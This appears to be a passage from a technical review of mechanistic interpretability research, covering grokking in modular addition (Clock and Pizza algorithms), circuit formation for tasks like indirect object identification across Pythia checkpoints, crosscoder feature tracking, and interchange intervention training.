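A network can contain a working algorithm and still answer wrongly if another part, which has memorized the training pairs, favours a wrong answer more strongly. The final scores add the contributions of both parts. Suppose that on an unseen pair, the memorizing part favours a wrong answer by 8 points, while the algorithm's lead for the right answer grows steadily from 0 to 10. The network's answer stays wrong until that lead passes 8, then becomes right at once. If the memorizing part's contribution also shrinks, the answer becomes right sooner, and the answers to many pairs can change within a short period.

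According to Nanda and colleagues, weight decay drives this shift. Both parts can fit the training examples, but the algorithm does so with smaller weights, so shrinking the memorizing part barely affects training performance. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, and they took much longer when weight decay was weaker. How long test accuracy lags behind the structure therefore depends partly on the weight decay setting.

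Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, observed a similar competition between groups of neurons. Their networks had to multiply three entries from a list of 40, each either 1 or -1, without being told which three. After the jump in test accuracy, six or eight of the 1,000 neurons were enough to reproduce the network's predictions. These neurons' weights were of ordinary size until slightly before the jump, when they began to grow rapidly while the weights of most other neurons shrank. This growth preceded the rise in test accuracy by much less than the Fourier structure did in modular addition.

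Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on modular addition and found that test accuracy was above chance before the jump. It matched the share of test pairs that a network could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example, such as answering 4 + 3 after training on 3 + 4. Some early success on unseen pairs therefore doesn't require rotation.

### Structure in networks that never generalize

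Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found an even larger gap between structure and accuracy. He trained networks with one layer of 256 neurons to add modulo 97, some of them with wrong labels on up to 30% of their examples. In each network, he found the dominant wave in every neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. He then discarded the weights and built a new network from ideal waves with the same frequencies and phases (a phase is a wave's starting point). He used square waves, which switch between two values, for the incoming weights because he had found that shape in the trained networks, and cosines for the outgoing weights.

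| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy of the trained network on unseen pairs | Accuracy after replacing its weights with ideal waves |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

Across these trained models, the measure of structure barely changes while accuracy falls from nearly perfect to below chance. The same procedure recovered substantial accuracy from checkpoints saved when the networks had just fitted their training examples. Swaroop concludes that the correct algorithm is largely encoded during memorization and that grokking sharpens it.

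However, much of the rebuilt networks' accuracy comes from the rebuilding procedure. Swaroop also built networks from scratch with random phases, requiring only that each neuron's outgoing phase equal the sum of its two incoming phases. These networks reached 98.5% accuracy with 256 neurons. A trained network therefore needs to supply little more than that relation between phases for a version rebuilt with ideal waves to be accurate. Swaroop reports that random weights did not produce the same effect, so the noisy networks had learned something relevant to the algorithm. But a network that scores 0.4% is not running the algorithm successfully, even if a researcher can use it to build one that does.

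When the structure appears to form also depends on which part of the network researchers measure. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition, the weights of the last layer usually form a visible circle before the input representations have settled. A researcher who measured only the input representations would therefore date the structure later.

### Clock and Pizza

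Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks that master modular addition do not always use the same procedure. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two main ways of using the circle, which they named Clock and Pizza. Alignment with one procedure is therefore not a reliable test of whether a network has finished learning.

The Clock, Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, has to multiply quantities that come from the two inputs, such as $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from each position by an attention weight that can depend on the inputs. Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers with constant attention, in which these weights never change. Such a network can add the two points on the circle but cannot multiply them in this way.

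The Pizza procedure starts from the point halfway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{E}_a$ and $\mathbf{E}_b$ are the positions of the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint lies in the direction of half the sum, or in exactly the opposite direction if the first factor is negative. The network still has to remove this ambiguity and double the angle. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ for every angle $t$. They are also easy to build from the network's neurons, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The final score of a candidate $c$ is approximately

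$$\big|\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor depends on how far apart the inputs are, and the second is the Clock's score. In arithmetic modulo 5 with $k = 1$, the pairs 1 and 1, 3 and 4, and 0 and 2 all have the answer 2. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 for every pair, whereas the Pizza gives it 1, 0.81 and 0.31 respectively. If two inputs are directly opposite, their midpoint is the centre of the circle and indicates no sum. Networks use several circles, which compensates for this because a pair that is nearly opposite on one can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

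"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two tests to distinguish the procedures. One, gradient symmetricity, measures how similarly a candidate answer's score responds to small changes in each input's representation. The Pizza adds the two representations first, so it responds the same way to changes in either, but in the Clock the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for a typical network with constant attention and 33.36% for one with ordinary attention.

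The second test, distance irrelevance, uses only the scores of correct answers. It divides the typical variation in these scores among pairs with the same difference $a - b$ by their variation over all pairs. A low value means the difference largely determines the score, as the Pizza formula predicts. The value was 0.17 for the first network and 0.85 for the second. On single circles from the first network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

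Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Stronger attention favoured the Clock, and wider networks switched to it only at higher attention strengths. Every run in these plots reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs, so how closely a network matches the Clock does not predict its accuracy. Many networks used neither procedure in its simple form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their inputs in clear circles, as did 12% or less of those with two to four layers.

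### Are they really different algorithms?

Two papers from 2025 argue that the two procedures differ less than they appear to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as versions of one strategy, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for instance, the number must be 10. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, though without a sharp boundary, and only the right answer belongs to every group. McCracken and colleagues calculate that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their measurements on Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks agree with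 this. They accept that the underlying circuits can still differ considerably.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in networks with ordinary or constant attention. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and found that both kinds of network arrange the input pairs in the flat disc that the Pizza's midpoints form. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock.

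They compared 703 networks of each type and found that the neurons in both transformers respond most strongly to similar pairs of inputs. Gradient symmetricity still differed greatly between the two types, and distance irrelevance differed moderately, but neither measure could classify every network correctly. A few neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also responded to the sum in a way that the disc does not explain. The evidence therefore fits a difference of degree better than two separate algorithms or no difference.

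Part of the disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm should include. If its only causal variable is the sum, Clock and Pizza count as the same algorithm. Replacing one input's sum with another's near the output would probably give the predicted answer in either network, and IIA would be high for both. A description that also specifies multiplication or averaging can separate them. Networks can therefore align closely with the sum-only description while reaching the answer in considerably different ways.

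Even networks that use the same detailed procedure can differ in how many neurons carry it out. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention to add modulo 31, using many learning rules. All the networks that grokked used the same rotation-based calculation, and none used the Pizza algorithm. With a standard rule, the first layer's outgoing weights were spread over the equivalent of about 154 of its 256 neurons. When every neuron received a training signal of equal size, that number rose to 254, while test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

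In the standard networks, the weights were spread almost evenly when the networks first mastered the training examples, then became concentrated before test accuracy rose. Networks with equal training signals generalized almost as well without this concentration. A structure can therefore reliably appear before the jump in test accuracy, and look like a sign of progress towards the general solution, without being necessary for the jump.

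## Task mechanisms during the pretraining of language models

The networks described so far learned narrow, artificial tasks. A general language model learns many abilities from ordinary text, and nobody knows in advance which calculations it will learn. Researchers therefore tend to work out how a finished model does one simple task, then look for the same mechanism in its earlier checkpoints.

Most of these studies use the Pythia models. When Biderman and colleagues released them, they had found no other set of models that combined a consistent design, a shared order of training data, and checkpoints that researchers could match to the exact text each model had been trained on. Training covered about 300 billion tokens. Pythia has no checkpoints between step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) and step 1,000 (2.1 billion), and many of the changes described below occur during or just after that gap.

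### The IOI task

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how an early language model, GPT-2 small, does this. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven groups, which in outline carry out three steps:

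1. Find the name that appears twice (John).
2. Suppress it, so that later heads pay less attention to it.
3. Copy the other name (Mary) to the end of the sentence.

Duplicate-token heads and induction heads do the first step. An induction head responds when a token has occurred before, and raises the probability of the token that followed it the first time. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) do the second step, and name-mover heads do the third. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only about 80% of such sentences right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their explanation.

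### Circuits across training and model size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for this mechanism and three others throughout Pythia's training. They tested the abilities of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and also searched for the mechanisms at all 154 checkpoints in the models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

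| Task | Example | Correct preference | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary over John | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he over she | 70 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 to 99 over 00 to 32 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are over is | 200 |

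For the first two tasks, they measured the difference between the two words' logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. A difference of 3 makes the right word about 20 times as likely as the wrong one.

The mechanisms were circuits, which are small sets of attention heads, other components and connections that can do the task without the rest of the model. To test a circuit, the researchers ran the model on the normal sentence but gave every connection outside the circuit its activations from a corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still preferred "Mary", the circuit was enough to do the task. They estimated each connection's importance from gradients and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance with no more than 5% of its connections.

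Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, and the two largest models learned no faster than the one with 160 million weights. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, immediately before the models learned the greater-than task. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are probably responsible for the models' IOI ability, since they also contribute most to the answer once a model can do the task.

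The timing is imprecise because the range from 2 to 8 billion tokens contains only about four checkpoints. The scoring could also miss a name-mover head that formed well before the ability, because it counts only heads in the circuit at a given checkpoint. When a model can't yet do the task, the circuit search has no performance to preserve, and Tigges and colleagues note that circuits from such checkpoints generally mean little.

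Similar timing across model sizes may partly reflect the data, since all Pythia models are trained on the same text in the same order. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn frequently needed skills first, which would make skills appear in the same order at every size.

### Different heads, same steps

After the models learned IOI, their performance stayed steady while the heads responsible for it changed. In the model with 160 million weights, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training, and other heads took over. A similar exchange happened late in training among the successor heads, which supply the next item in a sequence and contribute to the greater-than task.

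To check whether the algorithm had also changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each step depended on the expected type of head. For example, if disabling the name-mover and copy-suppression heads lowers the logit difference by 2.1, and disabling everything that feeds the output directly lowers it by 3.0, those heads account for 70% of the effect. They used similar ratios to measure how much the name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads, and how much the S-inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect repetition.

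In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, the ratios stayed roughly level from when the circuit was complete until the end of training. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The same broad algorithm therefore survived even though individual heads changed roles. Someone who followed only one head through training could wrongly conclude that the model had lost a mechanism.

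This stability holds at a fairly coarse level of description. At a ratio of 50%, other components account for half the effect, and the details differ between models. The copy-suppression heads lower the score of the correct name in GPT-2 small but that of the wrong name in Pythia. The 160-million-weight model does not use duplicate-token heads, although the larger ones do. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that other studies have also found that circuits for the same task vary with architecture and size. Tigges and colleagues studied one family of models and simple tasks, and they expect that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) examines how training after pretraining can also alter the IOI mechanism.

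### Worse than guessing before the algorithm works

Tigges and colleagues found that performance generally did not fall once a model had begun to learn a task. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a stage before this, early in training, when a Pythia model's accuracy at choosing between the two names drops well below the 50% expected from guessing. This happens at several model sizes and in independently trained versions.

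As the title indicates, the models learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated one. If every earlier mention of a name adds 1 to its score, the repeated name, John, gets 2 and the correct answer, Mary, gets 1, so the model always picks John. A model that has learned only to copy can therefore do worse than one that has learned none of the algorithm. During this period, a closer match between the model and the final algorithm would coincide with lower accuracy.

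The paper also reports that some causal effects reverse between early and late training, including in GPT-2 models and OLMo. It does not assume that these models share a circuit. The ratios in the 2024 study could not have revealed this early stage, because Tigges and colleagues calculated them only after all the expected types of head had appeared.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Other studies follow features rather than attention heads, which are large components that may do several jobs at once. A feature is a direction in activation space that responds to a recognizable pattern, such as plural nouns. A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning a dictionary of thousands of directions and rebuilding each activation vector from a few of them. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) uses this method to trace features across checkpoints, layers and model sizes,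 and reports clear thresholds in training time and model size at which features emerge.

Researchers could fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, but matching the entries afterwards is unreliable. Even two dictionaries for the same activations learn partly different features if their random starting values differ, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains. A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints together. It rebuilds the activation vector of checkpoint $t$ on token $x$ as

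$$\hat{a}_t(x) = b_t + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_{i,t}$$

The number $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on that token, and it is the same for every checkpoint. The vector $d_{i,t}$ is the feature's direction at checkpoint $t$, so the direction can change during training while the feature keeps its identity. The vector $b_t$ is the part that doesn't depend on the token.

Training the crosscoder minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty, which is the sum over features and checkpoints of $f_i(x)$ times the length of $d_{i,t}$. If a plural-noun feature does not help reconstruct the activations at step 512, the penalty shrinks its direction at that step to almost zero. If its direction has length 0.8 at step 5,000, a strength of $f_i(x) = 3$ on "teachers" adds a vector of length 2.4. The direction's length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

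In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features. Most features that were absent at the start began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how common each token is and which token tends to follow which. Crosscoders for two more Pythia training runs and a GPT-2 model showed much the same pattern.

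The lengths measure whether information is available. Ge and colleagues trained probes to detect the features at each checkpoint, and the probes' error fell as the length grew, with an average correlation of -0.867. As with any probe, this does not establish whether the model uses the feature.

A feature can also appear to start partway through training because the dictionary splits one concept into several features. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a part of training that didn't overlap with the others. Larger dictionaries split the concept into even more successive features. A graph of any one feature would show a sudden start and end, although the model represented repetition throughout.

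### From presence to effect

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured the causal effect of features on subject-verb agreement in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each. They fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layer of two or three checkpoints at a time. A feature's indirect effect is how much the model's preference for the correct verb form changes when the feature's strength is set to zero. They estimated this with integrated gradients, which add up the output's sensitivity to the feature at several steps between its original strength and zero.

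They then divided each feature's effect at each checkpoint by its total effect across the three checkpoints, and called the result RelIE. A feature with effects of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.25 has RelIE values of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The calculation ignores the sign of each effect, so a feature that harms performance counts as much as one that helps.

To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues deleted the ten most important features one at a time and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The ratio of the damage agreed closely with RelIE, with an average rank correlation of 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. A measure based only on the lengths of the directions averaged 0.787 and 0.843. The gap between the two measures was largest early in Pythia's training, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, where the correlations were 0.957 for RelIE and 0.710 for the lengths. A feature's presence is therefore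 a poorer guide to its use when ability is starting to develop. These figures validate RelIE's estimates of causal effect, but they do not measure how closely a feature's effect follows the model's accuracy.

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, show that a model's output can depend on only a small part of its representation. At eight checkpoints in each of seven models, they broke activations down into coordinates and learned which ones to keep. A selection equal to about 6.6% of the available coordinates closely preserved the models' predictions, with a typical accuracy loss of 0.8 percentage points. But it reconstructed the original activations hardly better than their average did. A method that aims to reconstruct activations can therefore find many features that have little effect on the model's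 predictions.

### How closely the onsets agree

The studies place the first mechanisms and the first gains in ability in the same small part of training:

| Models | Change | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, most sizes up to 2.8 billion weights | induction heads appear | soon after 2 billion |
| Pythia, 160 million to 2.8 billion weights | name-mover heads appear, during or just before IOI ability | 2 to 8 billion |
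| Pythia, 1 billion weights | agreement accuracy rises from about 50% to over 90% | 128 million to 4 billion |
| Pythia, 160 million and 6.9 billion weights | most new features begin to form | about 2 billion |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | features for the previous token appear | 2 to 10 billion |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | induction features appear | mostly 21 to 210 billion |

The attention heads and the abilities appear within a few billion tokens of each other, in a training run of 300 billion. The checkpoints are too far apart to show the timing much more precisely. Neither crosscoder study quantifies the delay between a feature's first effect and the first gain in accuracy.

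The last row shows how much the date a mechanism appears depends on what researchers track. Induction heads appear after about 2 billion tokens, while Ge and colleagues found that most induction features appear after at least ten times as many. They selected features in one middle layer that respond to particular repeated patterns, so a model may be able to continue repeated sequences in general long before it has these specialized features.

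Part of the agreement comes from the methods. Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints at which accuracy or activations changed sharply, so any new features they found had to appear between those points. Ge and colleagues had more checkpoints, but their method ties the scores to the model's ability. To study subject-verb agreement, they compared sentences with singular and plural subjects and used integrated gradients to divide the resulting difference in output among the features. A model that can't yet use the distinction responds almost identically to both sentences, so the scores must add up to nearly zero. As the model improves, the total has to grow, whichever features the dictionary contains.

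Their ablations are better evidence that particular features matter. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", keeping only a few dozen top features restored performance at checkpoints throughout training, and deleting them disrupted it. Random features had much less effect. For IOI, deleting the top features also seriously damaged performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task requires more than features which distinguish the two names. This fits the three-step algorithm, in which a model must also find the repetition and copy a name.

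### Features that change while accuracy does not

After 4 billion tokens of training, the billion-weight Pythia model's accuracy on agreement hardly changed, but its most influential features kept changing. At 1 billion tokens, some responded to word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists", or to single words such as "woman". By 4 billion tokens, the model also relied on a feature for plural nouns that refer to people. At 286 billion, new influential features included one for prepositions and one for nouns formed from verbs. Bayazit and colleagues see this as a shift from specific tokens to general grammatical categories.

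The labels depend on human judgement, and early features are often hard to interpret. Ge and colleagues also had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309.

OLMo's accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. BLOOM, a multilingual model, performed similarly on agreement at 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, but by the later checkpoint English, French, Spanish and Portuguese shared more of their most influential features. Two checkpoints can therefore be about equally accurate while one has a more general representation. The benchmark might be too easy to show a benefit from this generality, since general features could matter more on rare constructions or less common languages.

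The parts of the agreement circuit in the smaller Pythia model also changed during training. Ge and colleagues found three features for phrases such as "near the desk" that took turns having the largest influence. This supports, at a finer level than attention heads, the observation by Tigges and colleagues that components can replace one another without much change in performance.

### Studies that test a stated variable

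Most of this work shows that a component or feature affects the answer. A test for a causal variable also has to specify what value the model holds and predict how the answer changes when that value changes. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the value could be the repeated name or its position, which lead to different predictions.

In the base sentence, John and Mary go to the store and John gives the drink. In the source sentence, Mary and John go to the store and Mary gives the drink. The repeated name is different, but it comes first in both sentences. If the S-inhibition heads encode the name, replacing their value in the base with their value from the source should suppress Mary and change the answer to "John". If they encode the position, the swap should change nothing.

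Tigges and colleagues found circuits using a corrupted sentence that changes the name and the position together, so it cannot separate their effects. They came closer to separating them when checking which heads to include, by removing the positional information from the S-inhibition heads' output while keeping the information about the name. Attention shifted from Mary towards John, and the logit difference fell. Position therefore matters, though the finished circuit also uses information about the name. The study did not report IIA for either variable.

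The crosscoder studies do not specify such a variable. Their labels, such as "plural noun", come from reading the texts on which a feature is most active, and deleting the feature shows only that the model depends on it. A stronger test would change the feature from plural to singular and check whether the verb changes from "are" to "is" while everything else stays the same. Bernas and colleagues do not follow individual concepts through training, and they say that their results should not be read as onset times.

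In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) test specific grammatical distinctions during pretraining. They first compared several methods for changing the behaviour of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, and distributed alignment search (DAS) worked best. They then used it to follow two phenomena through the training of the one-billion-weight model. One was the rule that allows "ever" in "No student has ever left" but not in "The student has ever left". The other was the link between a question word and the gap it leaves later in a sentence, as in "what the dog chased". Both mechanisms developed in discrete stages, which resembles the jumps in the variable-lookup network more than the gradual improvement of a general skill.

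*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) applies interchange interventions to the indirect object identification (IOI) task across Pythia checkpoints. However, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can be high even in a model with random weights if the non-linear alignment map is flexible enough. An early rise in IIA is therefore evidence of a learned variable only if the same kind of map gives low IIA on the untrained model.

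## Changing the alignment by further training

Mechanisms and abilities develop together during pretraining, and both could depend on something else the model is learning. A more direct test is to change one and measure the other. Gupta and colleagues did this with models that solve Rubik's Cubes, but they measured the cube states with probes. Interchange interventions allow a closer test because researchers can train a network to pass them.

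### Training a network to pass the swaps

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method as interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher chooses the neurons that should hold the variable, and training changes the network's weights until swaps at those neurons have the effect that the algorithm predicts. The later distributed alignment search (DAS) keeps the weights fixed and learns where the network represents a variable.

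At each step, the training program performs an interchange intervention on these neurons and compares the result with the algorithm's output after the same swap. The loss adds up the mismatches over all pairs:

$$L = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(\mathcal{C}_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\ \mathcal{N}^{\theta}_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Here $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source. The first term, $\mathcal{C}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$, is the algorithm's output on the base when the causal variable $V$ is set to its value on the source. The second is the output of the network, with weights $\theta$, on the base when the neurons $\Pi(V)$ assigned to that variable are set to their activations on the source. Training adjusts the weights before the swapped layer through both the base run and the source run. If the loss reaches zero, every swap gives the predicted output and interchange intervention accuracy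 (IIA) is 1.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network for logical "and". Its first hidden neuron computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and its second computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.50 times the second. The network outputs "true" if the two activations sum to more than 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the algorithm takes its first variable from the source. Both variables are then true, so the output should be "true". In the network, the first neuron's 0.45 from the source and the second neuron's 0.50 from the base sum to only 0.95, so the output is "false". Six of the 32 swaps fail in this way, which gives an IIA of 81.25%.

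One training update on a failed swap raises the 0.45 to about 0.50 and the 0.50 to about 0.55, and slightly changes the output weights and threshold. All 32 swaps then succeed, and the answers to the four ordinary inputs stay the same. Alignment is now perfect, but performance could not improve because it was already perfect. To learn whether alignment improves performance, researchers need a task that ordinary training leaves partly unsolved.

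### Effects on generalization

One such task uses a square of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: the top right for 0 to 3, the bottom left for 4 to 6, and the bottom right for 7 to 9. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and had similar gaps at the other two positions. The network was then tested on combinations of digit and position that it had not seen.

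The algorithm's four variables are the identities of the four digits. Geiger and colleagues assigned each one to the matching quarter of an early layer in an image network. They also swapped activations between quarters, since a digit's identity means the same thing in every position. They compared IIT with two other ways of using the algorithm:

- Multi-task training adds small classifiers that must read each digit from the assigned neurons. Their errors also adjust the network, so it receives supervision on the variables but no swaps.
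- Data augmentation pastes a quarter of one image into another image, and the algorithm supplies the new answer.

All the networks answered more than 99% of the training images correctly.

| Training | IIA, training images | IIA, test images | Accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 88.80% | 20.60% | 0.00% |
| multi-task | 89.35% | 20.50% | 0.00% |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 99.47% | 16.88% | 0.09% |
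| data augmentation | 98.90% | 92.00% | 90.90% |
| IIT | 99.00% | 94.85% | 93.93% |
| IIT and multi-task | 99.10% | 96.64% | 96.01% |

### The algorithm or the extra supervision

The network trained without swaps between positions had the highest IIA on the training images but failed almost every test image, so high IIA on the training images was not enough for generalization. When the full method copies the activations for a 2 at the bottom left into the top-right quarter, the later layers have to handle a 2 at the top right, which the training images never contain. The algorithm provides the correct label for this new case. Data augmentation creates similar new combinations in the images themselves and comes within about three points of IIT, though the table doesn't report the spread across runs. Most of the gain on this task probably comes from training on new combinations with correct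 labels, whether they are introduced in the image or in a hidden layer.

The algorithm still matters, because it provides the labels and the knowledge that all four positions work alike. But the gain does not require a loss on hidden activations, since augmentation also raised IIA to 92.00% without training on any swaps. Image networks of this kind keep neighbouring parts of an image together in their early layers, so swapping a quarter of an early layer resembles swapping a quarter of the image.

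The second task provides stronger evidence that the swaps themselves help. A network receives a command, such as to walk to a small red circle, along with a map of a grid, and produces a sequence of moves. The algorithm's variables include the target's colour, size and shape and its distance in each direction. In one test, the targets were yellow squares, after training on yellow circles and red squares. Averaged over three runs, accuracy was 56.0% with ordinary training, 76.9% with multi-task training and 74.1% with IIT, so supervision on the variables could explain all of IIT's gain. In another test, with small cylinders, accuracy was 41.7%, 39.5% and 65.7%, respectively. Multi-task training did not help in this test, although its classifiers received the same information about size.

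IIA followed a similar pattern. For the yellow squares, it rose from 44.3% to 68.4% with multi-task training and to 70.6% with IIT. For the small cylinders, it rose from 35.6% to 45.8% with multi-task training and to 65.2% with IIT. Two harder tests remained mostly unsolved. On targets in a new direction, IIT alone reached 0.3%, and adding multi-task training raised this to 14.7%. On longer routes, IIT alone reached 10.2%, and adding multi-task training raised this to 25.8%.

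The third task was the inference problem with quantifiers and negations that BERT had partly solved in the 2021 study. The variable was the relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" entailing "eats some bread". When Geiger and colleagues assigned it to layer 6 or later, IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100%. Assigning it to the first few layers lowered accuracy, so training a network to represent a correct variable in an unsuitable layer can hurt performance.

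Data augmentation also gave perfect accuracy on this task, but with very low IIA, so the performance benefit did not depend on having the variable at the assigned neurons. Geiger and colleagues measured IIA only at places they had chosen in advance, so the network might still have encoded the variable elsewhere or along other directions. They could have used DAS to search for it.

None of these comparisons changes the algorithm while keeping the amount of supervision the same. Such a comparison could train a network to add a, b and c by computing either a + b or b + c first, using swaps of that intermediate sum. Both algorithms give the right answer on every ordinary input and supply equally many counterfactual outputs. The choice of algorithm would matter if only one improved generalization, but the extra supervision would be the better explanation if both helped equally.

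*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses the method to predict blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. The network must match an assumed causal graph, so its counterfactual outputs are only as reliable as that graph.

### Better entity tracking with the same circuit

Researchers can also start with a gain in performance and ask what happened to the mechanism. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared the language model Llama-7B with three versions of it that had been trained further. The task was entity tracking, in which each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

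They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and tested it by replacing the activations of all other heads with their averages. They then tested the same 72 heads in the other models without searching again.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, the 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations with users | 0.67 | 0.65 |
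| Goat-7B | arithmetic, through a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 0.01 or less. Training on arithmetic thus improved performance on a task about boxes, and the original circuit still accounted for most of the performance on that task. It accounted for only part of the gain, however. In Goat, the full model's accuracy rose by 16 percentage points, while that of the original heads alone rose by seven. New searches in Goat and FLoat found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones.

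The circuit tracks the position of the correct object in the list. One group of heads gathers information about each part of the prompt, and a second uses it to work out the position for the queried box. A third passes the position to the last token, and a fourth uses it to find the object and copy its name. Prakash and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts for which tracking the object and tracking its position would lead to different answers. In one base prompt, the document, pot and cross are in boxes X, Y and Z, and the question is about box X. In the source prompt, a book, cup and computer are in boxes A, B and C, and the question is about box C. Replacing the heads' activations on the base prompt with those from the source prompt should change the answer to "computer" if the heads carry the object, or to "cross", the third object in the base prompt, if they carry the position.

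These are interchange interventions under another name, and they showed the same division of work in all four models. The heads that fetch the object transferred it more reliably in the models with further training, by up to 20% in Goat. Alignment and accuracy therefore rose together, though partly because the two measures are linked by construction.

To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues moved activity between models, a method they call cross-model activation patching.

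1. They ran Llama and Goat on the same prompt.
2. They recorded the output of one group of heads in Goat's circuit.
3. They put it in place of the output of the same heads in Llama and let Llama finish its run.
4. They repeated this for each group, and then with FLoat in place of Goat.

Inserting the output of the object-fetching heads raised Llama's accuracy from 0.66 to the full 0.82. Inserting the output of the heads that pass on the position also raised it substantially. Llama could evidently use the other models' activations, which suggests that further training had kept their encoding of this information largely compatible with Llama's.

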